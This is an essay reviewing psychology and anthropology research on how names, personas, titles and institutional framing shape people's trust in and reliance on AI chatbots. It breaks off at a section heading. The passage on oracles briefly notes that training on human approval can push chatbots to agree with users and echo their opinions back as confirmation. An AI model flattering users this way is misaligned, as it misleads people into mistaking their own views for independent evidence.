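# How Names, Titles, Ceremonies and Official Endorsement Affect Trust in AI

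## The question and the terms it needs

The way an organisation presents an AI system may change how people treat its output. Suppose a finance manager has a draft budget to check and approve. The company might say the draft came from an AI tool that the manager recently started using. Or it might attribute the same draft to ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that joined the team six months ago, reports directly to the manager and appears on the department's organisational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used descriptions much like these to test how carefully managers check documents. The budget contains the same mistakes under either description, so any difference in how the manager handles it is due to the description.

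The question is whether social framing makes people see more agency and authority in a machine, and whether they then trust it and rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Social framing is everything people say or do around a machine that indicates what kind of thing it is, apart from how well it works. The simplest form is a name. A persona adds a manner, and often a face or voice, so that users meet the chatbot as a character. A title or credential may lend the system authority, which is a recognised standing that gives people a reason to accept what a speaker says without checking it. Institutional endorsement is formal recognition by an employer, government, church or developer, such as appointing the system to an office. Some organisations even use ritual, a formal, rule-governed act such as a swearing-in. A ritual works only if people perform it properly and others recognise it,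 and it has no physical effect on the thing at its centre.

The machine is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model. The model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and the chatbot writes a reply by repeating that prediction. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) distinguish the human-like cues that developers add on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon, from those that come from the training text. People wrote most of that text, and the model's output imitates its many first-hand accounts of human feelings and experiences. A chatbot without a name can therefore still write "I" and apologise for its mistakes. Experiments on framing mostly measure what a name or title adds to a system that already sounds like a person.

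### Seeing a person in a machine

Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human characteristics, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers often use one word for both this attribution and the human-like design of the machine, and they show why either can occur without the other. People attribute intentions to software with no human features, while some robots with carefully designed faces prompt no such attribution. Even when a human-like design does prompt it, people may interpret the same behavior differently. If a robot with eyes backs away as someone approaches, one onlooker may think it is frightened and another that it is being polite.

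The standard account of why people do this comes from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, who name three causes:

- **Knowledge about humans that comes readily to mind.** People know what it is like to be a person far better than they know anything about being a machine, so they reason from the familiar case. A human shape, voice or gesture brings that knowledge to mind more easily.
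- **The wish to predict.** People want to understand the things they deal with and to handle them competently. Treating a device as if it had motives offers a quick explanation of what it does, and the pull is stronger when the device is unfamiliar or malfunctions.
- **The wish for company.** In work that Phillips and de Visser review, people who felt disconnected from others described their pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic than better-connected people did. Reminding people of their existing relationships reduced the tendency.

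On this theory, a name or job title would act mainly through the first cause, and a companion persona through the third. The theory also implies that the same persona should affect people who are lonely or confused by the system more than experts with busy social lives.

The first cause applies strongly to conversation, because until recently only people could hold one. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, much as people see a face in a cloud. They suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. Users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early and very simple chatbot, also read understanding and empathy into its replies.

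Psychologists have studied how people divide up "human characteristics". In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a grown man, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked a single question about each pair, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, and together the surveys covered eighteen mental capacities. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, found two. *Experience* included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six other capacities. *Agency* included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. *Mind Perception Influences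 Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarises the robot's ratings as moderate in agency and low in experience.

The two dimensions were linked to different moral judgements. People's view that a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. So a manager could credit ALEX-3 with planning and judgement, and blame it for a bad budget, without believing that it can suffer.

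The division of mind into experience and agency is less firmly established than its fame suggests. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%, and the analysis used average scores for only thirteen characters. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that later studies have found one, two or three dimensions, and that people generally see less mind in AI systems than in living things. A robot's role also seems to matter, since people credit social robots with more emotional capacity, but no more cognitive capacity, than robots that do economic work. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar split for ChatGPT between experience and "intelligence". It cites a survey of 300 US residents in which 67% attributed some level of consciousness to the chatbot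 after interacting with it.

From here on, "attribution of agency" means judging that something acts on its own intentions, whether or not it does. This is narrower than Gray and colleagues' agency factor, which includes memory. A person can credit a machine with an excellent memory without making that judgement.

Talking about a machine's intentions also does not show that the speaker believes in them. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) illustrates this with a chess computer, whose next move an opponent might try to predict in three ways. In the *physical stance*, the opponent works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. In the *design stance*, the opponent works from the program and assumes it runs as designed. The best chess computers were already too complex for this in 1971, even for their designers. That leaves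 the *intentional stance*, in which the opponent credits the computer with information and goals, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it.

Dennett said explicitly that taking this third stance is a practical decision. A person can take it without believing that the computer really has beliefs and desires, and can drop it when the machine breaks and someone has to look at the wiring. This makes it hard to measure attribution of agency from how people talk. Someone who says "It thinks I want the quarterly figures" may believe the software has a mind, or may be using the shortest available description of a fault.

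### Trust, reliance and their measures

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve a person well in a situation where that person could be harmed. Reliance means acting on the system's output, whatever the person feels about it, so it is a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a tired analyst may paste in a chatbot's summary while thinking poorly of it.

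Overtrust is trusting a system more than its actual reliability warrants. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, or failing to check output that one had reason and means to check. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance therefore requires people to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) puts it. Deference is a kind of reliance in which a person replaces their own judgement with the system's because of its supposed standing or knowledge. A junior doctor who drops a sound diagnosis because "the hospital's AI consultant" disagrees is deferring, whereas the tired analyst relies without deferring.

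Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, used one seven-point item for trust in a model's outputs and forty more for the mental capacities people attribute to it, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Rating scales are easy to use, but they have two weaknesses. A trust score of six out of seven cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%, so a rating alone cannot establish overtrust. Some questionnaires also mix the concepts that researchers want to relate. Phillips and de Visser list a measure of "anthropomorphic response" that includes trust as one of its five parts. If a study used this measure to show that anthropomorphism goes with trust, the overlap would account for part of the correlation.

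Incentivised trust games measure trust using real money. A player receives a small sum and may pass any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount passed, often by three, and the partner decides how much to return. Passing more exposes the player to a greater loss, so researchers use the amount as a measure of trust. However, the amount also depends on how willing the player is to take risks, and trusting a partner to share money is different from trusting its advice on a budget.

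The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, which is how often a person's final answer matches the system's. Agreement includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. For numerical estimates, the *weight of advice* measures how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first guesses 100, sees the system's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5.

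None of these shows overreliance unless the researcher knows which advice was wrong. One solution is to plant errors, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 participants solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot, inserted plausible falsehoods into its replies, and then checked the finished work for those falsehoods. This is probably the most direct measure available, but the behaviour it records still depends on the conditions of the experiment. The researchers set time limits so that participants would need the chatbot to finish, so some of what they observed may reflect haste rather than trust.

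### A worked example

Suppose an assistant correctly answers 80 of 100 questions, and Ana accepts every answer. She scores 80%, but her overreliance rate is 20/20, or 100%, because she accepts all 20 wrong answers.

Ben rejects half of the wrong answers and a few of the right ones, say 10 and 4. His overreliance rate is 10/20, or 50%, and his underreliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. He keeps 76 right answers. His final score depends on what he writes in place of the 10 wrong answers he rejected: if he gets all of them right he reaches 86%, and if he gets none right he stays at 76%, which is worse than Ana. In general, for an assistant with accuracy *a*, a user with underreliance rate *u* and overreliance rate *o*, and a probability *k* that the user answers correctly after rejecting a wrong answer,

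accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*k*.

For Ben this comes to 0.76 + 0.10*k*, so he beats Ana only if *k* is above 0.4.

Carla also rejects 14 answers, but she picks them at random. On average about 11 of them were right and 3 were wrong.

| User | Answers accepted | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Ben | 86 | 50% | 5% | 76–86% |
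| Carla | 86 | 86% | 14% | 69–72% |

Ben and Carla agree with the assistant equally often, so an experiment that recorded only agreement could not tell them apart. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) avoids this problem by separately scoring how often people accept correct advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong.

Ana's 100% may still reflect her best policy if she knows little about the subject and has no way to check. Some researchers would count as overreliance only the cases in which she would have done better alone. If she could have answered 5 of the 20 correctly without help, this stricter definition gives 5 cases of overreliance instead of 20. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report very different amounts of overreliance from the same behaviour.

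### The argument and its rival

Much of the worry about names, titles and ceremonies rests on an argument that writers seldom set out in full. Akbulut and colleagues give a good part of it when they warn that human-like features lead users to trust a system and grow attached to it, and so to rely on it too heavily. It has four premises:

1. Social framing raises the attribution of agency to a machine.
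2. Attributing more agency to a machine raises trust in it.
3. More trust produces more reliance.
4. The added reliance exceeds what the machine's accuracy warrants.

The premises need different evidence because the first is about belief, the second links a belief to an attitude, and the third links that attitude to behaviour. A study that finds that people rate a named chatbot as more intentional tests only the first premise. In a simple linear model, the effects along the chain also multiply. If each of the first three steps had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, framing would change reliance through this route by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which few experiments could detect.

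The fourth premise depends on facts about the machine as well as the user. If a persona led Ben to accept everything, as Ana does, his overreliance rate would double from 50% to 100%. But his accuracy would fall only if he had been getting more than 4 of those 10 replacement answers right. With a *k* of 0.2, the persona would raise his accuracy from 78% to 80%.

A title can also lead to careless checking without affecting trust. Wiles and colleagues suggest that approving the output of a tool, such as a spreadsheet, feels like signing off one's own work, so people expect to verify it. Approving an employee's work feels like supervision, and supervisors tend to attribute a mistake to whoever made it. This makes some sense with a human employee, whom an employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss, but nobody can do this to ALEX-3 in any meaningful way. People come to see the AI system as responsible,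 although only the humans and the organisation around it can answer for the error. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an "accountability wedge".

On this account, the manager need not think ALEX-3 is more reliable than the nameless tool. The manager checks less because the budget is now someone else's responsibility. Attributing agency to ALEX-3 may still play a part, since Gray and colleagues found that agency was closely linked to deserving punishment, but it would do so by shifting blame rather than raising confidence.

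The two accounts predict different results. If the title works by raising trust, trust ratings should rise and the manager should see less need for anyone to review the draft again. If it works by making the manager feel less responsible, trust ratings could stay the same while the manager accepts less of the blame for errors and checks less thoroughly, but asks more often for a second reviewer. The accounts also call for different remedies, since a manager who already knows that ALEX-3 makes mistakes will gain little from a warning about its error rate.

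## How anthropologists explain agency in made things

Anthropologists have studied cases like ALEX-3's since the nineteenth century, when Edward Tylor called the attribution of life to inanimate things "animism". They wanted to know why people pray to statues, feed them or blame them even though they know the statues are wood or stone. *Art and Agency* (Gell, 1998) gives one of the most detailed answers. Alfred Gell, a British social anthropologist, set out to explain works of art, but his theory also covers idols, dolls, cars and land mines. It holds that a thing's agency depends on how people deal with it, regardless of what it is made of.

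### From a trace to an intention

Gell's theory starts from a kind of guess, such as inferring fire from smoke or friendliness from a smile. The guess can be wrong, since smoke can be made without fire and a smile can deceive. Gell takes two terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, *index* for a thing that lets an observer infer a cause and *abduction* for the inference. Abduction has the form "if *p* then *q*; *q*; therefore *p*", which is a logical fallacy because something else may have produced *q*. People still use it constantly because any event has countless possible explanations and they need a way to narrow them down.

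Gell focuses on cases where people infer that someone's intention caused what they see. A person who finds a suggestively chipped stone on a beach might wonder whether it is a prehistoric handaxe, which would mean that someone made it as a tool. Smoke from a field that farmers have set alight also leads people to infer an intention, while smoke from a natural blaze does not. Gell calls this inference from a physical thing to an intention the "abduction of agency".

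Gell defines an agent as anyone or anything that people see as starting a chain of events through an act of mind, will or intention. He leaves the question of what really has a mind to philosophers, and studies the everyday notions people act on, including some that no philosopher would defend.

The book's best-known example is Gell's own car, a Toyota that his family called Toyolly, or Olly for short. Gell describes it as reliable and considerate, because it breaks down only in minor ways and only when it "knows" that nobody will be much inconvenienced. If it failed in the middle of the night, far from home, he would call this "an act of gross treachery" and blame the car, not himself or the mechanics. He admits that these feelings are somewhat bizarre, but guesses, without survey data, that 99% of car owners share them.

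To explain how a car can be an agent without having intentions, Gell first separates *primary* agents, who have intentions of their own, from *secondary* agents, the things through which primary agents act on the world. Pol Pot's soldiers laid land mines in Cambodia, and they are morally responsible for the harm because a mine cannot choose whether to explode. But without the mines, the soldiers could not have maimed people in places they had long since left. Gell therefore treats the soldiers and their mines together as the agent.

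Gell also treats agency as relational. Every agent has a *patient*, the party it acts on, and the two can change places. When the Toyota strands its owner, the car is the agent and the owner is the patient. When the owner kicks the car, the roles reverse. On this account, nobody has to decide whether cars in general are agents. Gell mentions that a few philosophers would count computers with suitably "intelligent" software as true agents, but sets that aside as a separate question.

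Seeing agency in a thing lets people feel betrayed by it, but does not automatically make them trust it more. Gell describes his Toyota as both considerate and capable of treachery, and he also attributes agency to land mines, which nobody trusts. The argument that social framing leads to overtrust depends on a link from agency to trust that Gell's theory does not provide.

### Two ways to make a thing a someone

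Gell's chapter on idols describes two methods of turning an object into a quasi-person. The external method is to give the object a role and behave towards it accordingly. In ancient Egyptian temples, a priest opened the god's shrine each morning, prostrated himself, sprinkled the statue with water, dressed it in linen, painted it, and set out bread, beef, geese and wine. Some of these statues were less than half a metre tall. Gell argues that the routine gave the statues agency in much the way that adults draw agency out of small children by waking, washing and feeding them as people.

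The statue has little to do in return, since a guest of very high rank accepts offerings with calm dignity and a statue's stillness suits that role perfectly. Gell compares it to the Life Guards in Whitehall, who stay motionless on duty while tourists poke umbrellas at their horses. But he concedes that the comparison exposes a weakness, because everyone assumes the guardsman is silently swearing, whereas nothing about a motionless statue suggests any such inner life. The external method also doesn't explain why people carve idols to look human, since the same routine would work on a plank, and the ancient Greeks did worship planks.

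The internal method gives the object an inside. Gell imagines a perfectly smooth ball of black basalt. Believers can declare that it has a mind, but nothing in its shape helps them to picture one. If someone drills two holes in it, the holes look like eyes, which suggest that something inside is looking out. Shutting the undrilled ball in a box also works, because the ball then seems to be the mind and the box its body. In both cases, the maker creates a boundary and lets viewers imagine a mind behind it. The Egyptian statues had inlaid eyes, and they stood in a closed ark, inside a shrine, in the dark centre of a temple, where ordinary worshippers rarely saw them. Gell writes the relationship as a ratio, idol : temple :: mind : body.

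Eyes matter especially in Hindu worship, where *darshan* is the blessing that a worshipper receives by seeing the god and being seen. When two people make eye contact, each sees the other seeing them. Gell suggests that, in the same way, a worshipper who looks into a statue's eyes becomes aware of herself as something the statue is looking at, and that she doesn't have to conclude that stone can see for this to happen.

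### Where a chatbot fits and where it does not

Employers and developers use both methods on AI systems, knowingly or not. ALEX-3's place on the organisational chart is external, because it signals that staff should treat the software as a colleague. The "typing" icon is closer to the internal method, because it suggests that someone behind the screen is composing a reply. In *From Interiority to Interaction*, Tamura lists this animation and phrases such as "I think" among the features of ChatGPT that nudge users towards treating its output as communication. Like the holes in the basalt ball, "I think" implies a place where thinking happens. A reply that refers to something the user mentioned earlier may have an effect like the statue's eyes, because the system seems to have noticed the user.

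Chatbots differ from the idols Gell discusses because they answer back. Gell imagines giving an idol more and more human abilities, such as warmth, a heartbeat, speech and the ability to play tennis. The idol turns into an ordinary person or a marvellous automaton, which people might admire at Madame Tussaud's but would not revere, and it becomes no more worthy of worship. Worshippers regard a talking statue as a miracle because statues do not normally talk. A chatbot replies every time, so on Gell's reasoning it belongs with the automata, and greater fluency should make people admire it but not revere it.

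Silence also protects an idol from mistakes. A child playing with a doll imagines the doll's thoughts, and Gell suggests that worshippers may do the same for a god, so neither the doll nor the god can say anything out of character. A chatbot can break the impression of a separate mind by contradicting itself or missing an obvious point. But its users have much less to imagine, because they receive sentences they did not write and could not have predicted. That is a good reason to expect a chatbot to create this impression more easily than a doll does.

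Language is another difficulty, because Gell limits the theory to visible, physical, unique objects. He excludes language because he holds that people understand words by convention, not by guessing at causes. Almost everything a chatbot presents is language, so this restriction, strictly applied, would exclude chatbots, but it is probably too narrow. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch, in *A theory of art* (1999), a review of Gell's book, points out that listeners can understand a message only if they work out what the speaker intends. Someone who reads "Are you sure you want to send this?" knows the words by convention, but still has to guess why the question appeared.

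Bloch also complains that Gell blurs two different ways of finding a mind in an object. People may treat the object as a relay between persons, like a letter, or they may credit it with a mind of its own. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, a user who treats it as a relay wonders what the developer or an advertiser stood to gain, while a user who credits it with a mind wonders how much it knows about hotels. In the University of Michigan interview *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, the anthropologist Webb Keane warns against granting AI too much power while forgetting the corporations behind it. A persona may therefore do harm by directing suspicion away from the people who deserve it, even if it doesn't increase the user's confidence in the machine.

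### Why oracles carry authority

A child may regard a doll as her best friend without relying on it for advice. Research on divination comes closer to explaining why people defer to a thing. Divination means seeking answers from gods or other hidden powers by reading signs, such as the fall of lots, the movements of birds or the marks on an animal's entrails. Its authority seems to come from the answer appearing independent of the asker, who cannot choose how the lots will fall, and from the fact that nobody can see how the question leads to the answer, so there is no reasoning to find fault with.

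Keane and Shapiro (2023), in *Deus ex machina*, describe divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba. Traditionalists there use it in uncertain and troubling situations, especially moral or political ones, but not for ordinary technical or farming questions. They do not try to explain how it works, and Keane and Shapiro think this opacity is part of its power.

One argument is that chatbots share the features that give oracles authority. Even the builders of a large language model cannot explain why it gives a particular answer, because a full explanation would be at least as long and complicated as the model. The model has no body, and it draws on more information than any person could know. It also presents one confident answer, although it works by estimating which response is most likely. According to this argument, people associate these qualities with gods and so feel drawn to ask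 a chatbot their hardest questions. An interview in University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023) likewise says that people treat chatbots as "more-than-human oracles", and compares them with the I Ching and with Yoruba divination by cowrie shells.

Divination and chatbots only seem independent of people. A human diviner interprets the entrails, and people wrote the text the model learned from. Keane and Shapiro recall Cicero's worry that charlatans would use divination to manipulate people. Whoever controls a chatbot can manipulate users in the same way, by changing what it says while they believe its answers come from somewhere beyond human interests.

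This argument relies on analogy, with no measurements, and part of it is out of date. Keane and Shapiro wrote in July 2023 that bots would not give their sources or offer links, but many chatbots now do both. The Sumba case also differs from ordinary chatbot use because the diviners there keep their oracle for rare questions whose answers are hard to check. People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, and often find out within minutes that the answer was wrong. Such frequent, visible failures ought to weaken an oracle's authority.

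A chatbot is also less independent of the asker than drawn lots are. The asker's hopes do not affect how lots fall, but a chatbot's answer changes with the wording of the question, and training on human approval can push it towards agreeing with the user. Someone who does not know this may mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for outside confirmation.

Keane and Shapiro want chatbots to show some of their evidence and make clear that they deal in probabilities, which would make them less like oracles. But if Tamura is right about "I think", a chatbot that hedges in the first person may sound less divinely certain and more like a thoughtful person. Giving a plain figure with a link to its source would avoid sounding human in this way.

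### Magic, expertise and the skilled user

In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence*, Cearns (2026) extends the argument from chatbots to AI in general. Cearns argues that AI's authority rests partly on its technical capacity and partly on how people frame it, as opaque, powerful or beyond ordinary understanding. The idea comes from Gell's earlier essays on magic and technology. In the New Guinea highlands of the late nineteenth century, people made salt by burning water plants, filtering the ashes and evaporating the brine, and they recited magic formulae at different stages. The work still required skill, and the recitations gave that skill authority by placing it within a symbolic system.

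One of Cearns's cases shows the limits of that authority. A local government in Britain used machine-learning software that combined information about parents from several public agencies and produced a risk profile for each child. Like divination, the software was supposed to reveal the future, but its opacity did not stop people from disputing whether it should inform social workers or replace their decisions. *Artificial intelligence* does not measure how often people accept an AI system's answer because of its mystique rather than its record or convenience. The framework is still being developed. *The magic of AI* (2026), an introduction in the journal *Anthropological Theory*, proposes "the magic of AI" as a new concept for studying AI's social life.

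*Virtually Shamans* (Hau and Krause-Jensen, 2025) compares people who write prompts, the instructions given to a chatbot, to shamans, who mediate between the ordinary world and a hidden one. Hau and Krause-Jensen think prompting resembles ritual because it takes special techniques to communicate with something both rational and mysterious. Most prompting is not ritual in the sense used here, because a ritual depends on people recognising it, while a change to a prompt alters the computation whether anyone recognises it or not. A phrase that users keep adding out of habit, though it makes no difference, is closer to ritual. Shamans also usually act on behalf of other people, so the comparison may suit an office where one colleague consults the chatbot for everyone else better than it suits a person working alone. People in such an office might defer to the colleague as much as to the machine.

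### Why knowing better may not help

The worshippers Gell describes know that the idol is an image, and most chatbot users know that they are using software. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) tries to explain why this knowledge makes so little difference. People read others' inner states by sensing what inner state would make them behave the same way. In a person, a patient and helpful reply would come from care, so the user feels cared for. A chatbot has no posture or movement to read, so users respond to the rhythm of turn-taking, the speed of replies and apparent self-disclosure instead. They do all this quickly, before they reflect.

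The article draws on a study of users of Replika, a companion chatbot. One user said of the chatbot that "she's not real", but also that the two of them "really" loved each other. Some users kept using the app partly because they felt that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and they imagined it waiting by the phone.

The article differs from ordinary theories of anthropomorphism in its claim about culture. Societies with animist traditions expect to meet persons who are not human, and they have rules about how to approach them and what people owe them. According to the article, modern secular societies have largely lost these rules but still perceive such persons. Western users therefore feel a presence in the chatbot but have no custom for how far the relationship should go. The article calls this condition "Turing animism."

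The psychological half of this explanation fits well with what happened to ELIZA's users, but the cultural half has little evidence so far. The article contains no new data, assumes Western users throughout, and acknowledges that it cannot explain why users respond so differently. A proper test would compare people who grew up with rules for dealing with non-human persons and people who did not. The claim that disclaimers and education will have only minimal effects is also a problem, because what people were told about their partner mattered a good deal in at least one experiment the article itself cites. The title of that paper, by Kleinert and colleagues (2026), reports that AI beat humans at creating closeness "but only when labelled as human".

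Tamura, by contrast, warns against the "interiority trap", the assumption that anything that takes part in communication, care or ritual must have a mind. Robots already appear in funeral rites and chatbots help people through grief, though no one has established that either feels anything. Tamura borrows from the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David the idea that people come to treat an entity as a person in the course of socialising with it, rather than first deciding that it is one.

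At a community meeting in Japan, for example, an AIBO robot dog walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around, and then walked through it. Its developers might have blamed the sensors, but its owner, who had rushed to pull it out, attributed the incident to the dog's mischievous personality. Tamura adds that people would have seen a malfunction if the owner had not intervened. This is plausible, but a single anecdote cannot establish it.

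Tamura also distinguishes being a communicator from being a person, following the sociologist Elena Esposito. The early Google search page communicated with its users, but hardly anyone took it for a person. Relatives may feel the presence of a person in a brain-dead patient who cannot communicate. A chatbot's ability to answer therefore doesn't guarantee that people will treat it as a person, so a name, a title or an office could affect whether they do.

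Tamura's warning is sound, since a social role is poor evidence of a mind. But what happens inside the machine still matters. ALEX-3 can have an employee's place on the organization chart and still get the budget wrong, and whether it does depends on how the system works.

### Convention and psychology

Robert Layton, an anthropologist at Durham University, criticises a different part of Gell's theory. Gell wanted to show that objects affect people directly, without a cultural code that viewers have to learn. Layton replies in *Art and agency, a reassessment* that viewers need such a code even to recognise whose intention an object expresses. Westerners who look at African figures studded with nails tend to see suffering, because they know Christian images of it. The figures' original audience read them through a different tradition. According to Bloch, people in the Congo drove in the nails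 when they swore oaths, and expected the figure to hurt them if they lied.

Layton finds the land-mine example misleading for the same reason. The mines that Pol Pot's soldiers buried shattered Cambodians' limbs, which buried pictures of the *Mona Lisa* would not have done. Similarly, an electric fence shocks anyone who touches it, but the falling figure and jagged flash on its warning sign affect only people who understand them.

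Names and job titles work like the sign. "Doctor" in front of a chatbot's name means nothing to someone who does not know the title, and a place on an organisational chart matters more in a firm where people defer to rank. Layton's objection makes the theory more useful for studying AI because it implies that the same framing will affect different groups differently, so a result from American managers may not hold for Japanese nurses.

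Layton also asks why people use images if, as Gell claims, an image and a person can hold almost equivalent positions in a social network. Why not have someone sit motionless in place of the Buddha's statue? The same question applies to "AI employees". A company installs one because, unlike a human employee, it draws no salary and never sleeps. Staff who deal with it every day are constantly reminded of those differences, which work against the title's suggestion that it is an employee.

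Bloch's main criticism is that Gell's psychology is underdeveloped. Gell uses "agency" in several slightly inconsistent senses and often writes as if recognising an intention were easy. Some psychologists think people recognise intentions by imagining themselves in the other's place, while others think people rely on an innate "theory of mind", a set of assumptions about how beliefs and desires produce actions. Gell appears to adopt the second view without defending the choice, while the article on Turing animism relies on something closer to the first.

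The choice between these theories matters because they suggest different patterns in how people see chatbots. If users project themselves onto chatbots, those who hate repeating themselves should be quicker to suspect that a chatbot is annoyed by a repeated question. If users instead apply general assumptions about minds, their own temperament should matter less.

### Practice, belief and what an experiment could check

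Gell argues that treating an idol as a person does not show that worshippers believe it is alive. Worshippers are amazed by reports that a statue has bled or moved, and they would not be if they already thought it was a living thing. Gell concludes that they believe the idol can hear them, but not that it is biologically alive. He also denies that the Egyptian priests were pretending when they made offerings to idols. They were doing their job, and they understood a god to eat by receiving offerings.

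Gell's Toyota example involves less belief. He says the car has no goals independent of the family's use of it, so calling it treacherous looks much like taking Dennett's intentional stance while angry. Cearns takes a similar view of chatbots. People who speak to one as if it had intentions may be using a familiar kind of relationship to find out what an unfamiliar thing can do.

Bloch also notes that nobody really knows what people believe while they play with dolls, and suggests that a player may switch constantly between accepting the doll as a being with intentions and refusing to. If chatbot users do the same, a questionnaire will record whichever state the question prompts, and "Do you believe this program has intentions?" probably prompts scepticism.

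Behaviour is also ambiguous, since people may thank a chatbot out of habit. It reveals more when treating the thing as a person and treating it as a machine call for different actions. A driver may shout at the car and then ring a mechanic, much as a user may scold a chatbot for a wrong figure and then rewrite the prompt. A user who keeps a chatbot open for fear of hurting it has gone further, because doing so makes sense only if the chatbot can be hurt.

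This complicates the argument that social framing produces overreliance by making people see an agent. On Gell's external account, people act toward a thing as an agent before they form beliefs about its mind. The careless checking that Wiles and colleagues trace to a sense of supervising could arise this way, without the manager forming any view about ALEX-3's mind. Researchers who measured only belief would miss this effect, and correcting the belief would not remove it.

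Gell proposed no experiments, and parts of the theory can absorb almost any observation. The founder of the Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, is said to have lost faith in idols at fourteen, when he saw a mouse run over a statue of Shiva that did nothing to stop it. Gell answers that Shiva, a god famous for his asceticism, may have chosen to keep still. No physical test could settle that dispute. Claims about how people respond are easier to test, provided that every participant sees the same output from the chatbot:

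| Claim | What the experimenter varies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct creates the agent (Gell) | Participants brief the chatbot and give it feedback like a colleague, or enter the same information in a form | Those who treat it as a colleague blame it more for errors, even if both groups deny that it has a mind |
| A hidden interior suggests a mind (Gell) | A "typing" icon or a blank screen during an equal delay | The icon raises the attribution of agency |
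| Agency depends on the relationship (Gell) | Participants need the answer themselves, or watch someone else who does | When the chatbot fails, those who needed it see more intention in the failure |
| Opacity gives authority (Keane and Shapiro) | The answer comes with or without its evidence | People accept wrong answers more often when they see no evidence |
| Framing depends on convention (Layton) | People who do or do not know a title see it attached to the chatbot | The title affects only those who know it |

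If people who depend on a chatbot see more intention in its failures, that would support Gell, but it would equally support Epley and colleagues, who trace anthropomorphism partly to the wish to predict and control. The test of opacity could easily contradict Keane and Shapiro, because a plausible list of evidence may make a wrong answer more convincing. Comparing participants who brief the chatbot like a colleague with those who use a form would tell researchers the most about whether treating a chatbot like a person can change how people assign blame, even if they don't believe it has a mind. But if those who briefed it like a colleague also became more likely to say it had a mind, the experiment could not show whether the behaviour or the belief had changed how they assigned blame.

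## Giving a chatbot a name and a personality

A proper name such as "Alex" refers to one individual, while "the assistant" could mean any assistant. People who talk about Alex soon find it awkward to keep saying "it", and using "he" or "she" brings assumptions about gender. A name also makes praise and blame easier to assign. "Alex got the dates wrong" is a natural remark in a meeting, whereas "the language model's output had the wrong dates" is more likely to make someone ask who checked it.

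### One mind or several

Names affect how many individuals people think they are dealing with. *You Had Me at Hello* (Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, 2022) showed 166 people animated storyboards in which three robots behind a help desk introduced themselves. The 42 versions varied who spoke, whether the robots said "I am" or "we are", and whether each had its own name, shared one, or went by a description such as "red unit". Participants described whom they could interact with and rated how unified the group seemed. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 52 for robots with individual human names and 85 for robots that shared a human name. They averaged 66 when the robots said "I am" and 87 when they said "we are". One participant wrote that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units."

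Names may also affect which robot people see as in charge. In versions where only one of the three robots spoke and had a name, 21% of the relationships participants described put one robot in charge of the others, compared with 1% when every robot had its own name and voice. The other two robots' silence could explain this difference just as well as their lack of names. The researchers tested only 42 of several hundred possible combinations of cues, so they could not work out how the cues interact.

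Counting chatbots is harder than counting robots, because one model can hold millions of conversations at once under any number of names. An app might offer "Maya", a writer, and "Tom", a fact-checker, and run both on the same model. A user who sees them as two individuals could take Tom's approval as a second opinion, although Tom would probably miss the same errors as Maya. If a developer replaces the model behind "Maya" but keeps the name, users may transfer their trust in the old model to a new one that makes different mistakes. Bejarano and colleagues did not measure trust, so both of these effects are guesses based on how people count robots.

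### What usually comes with a name

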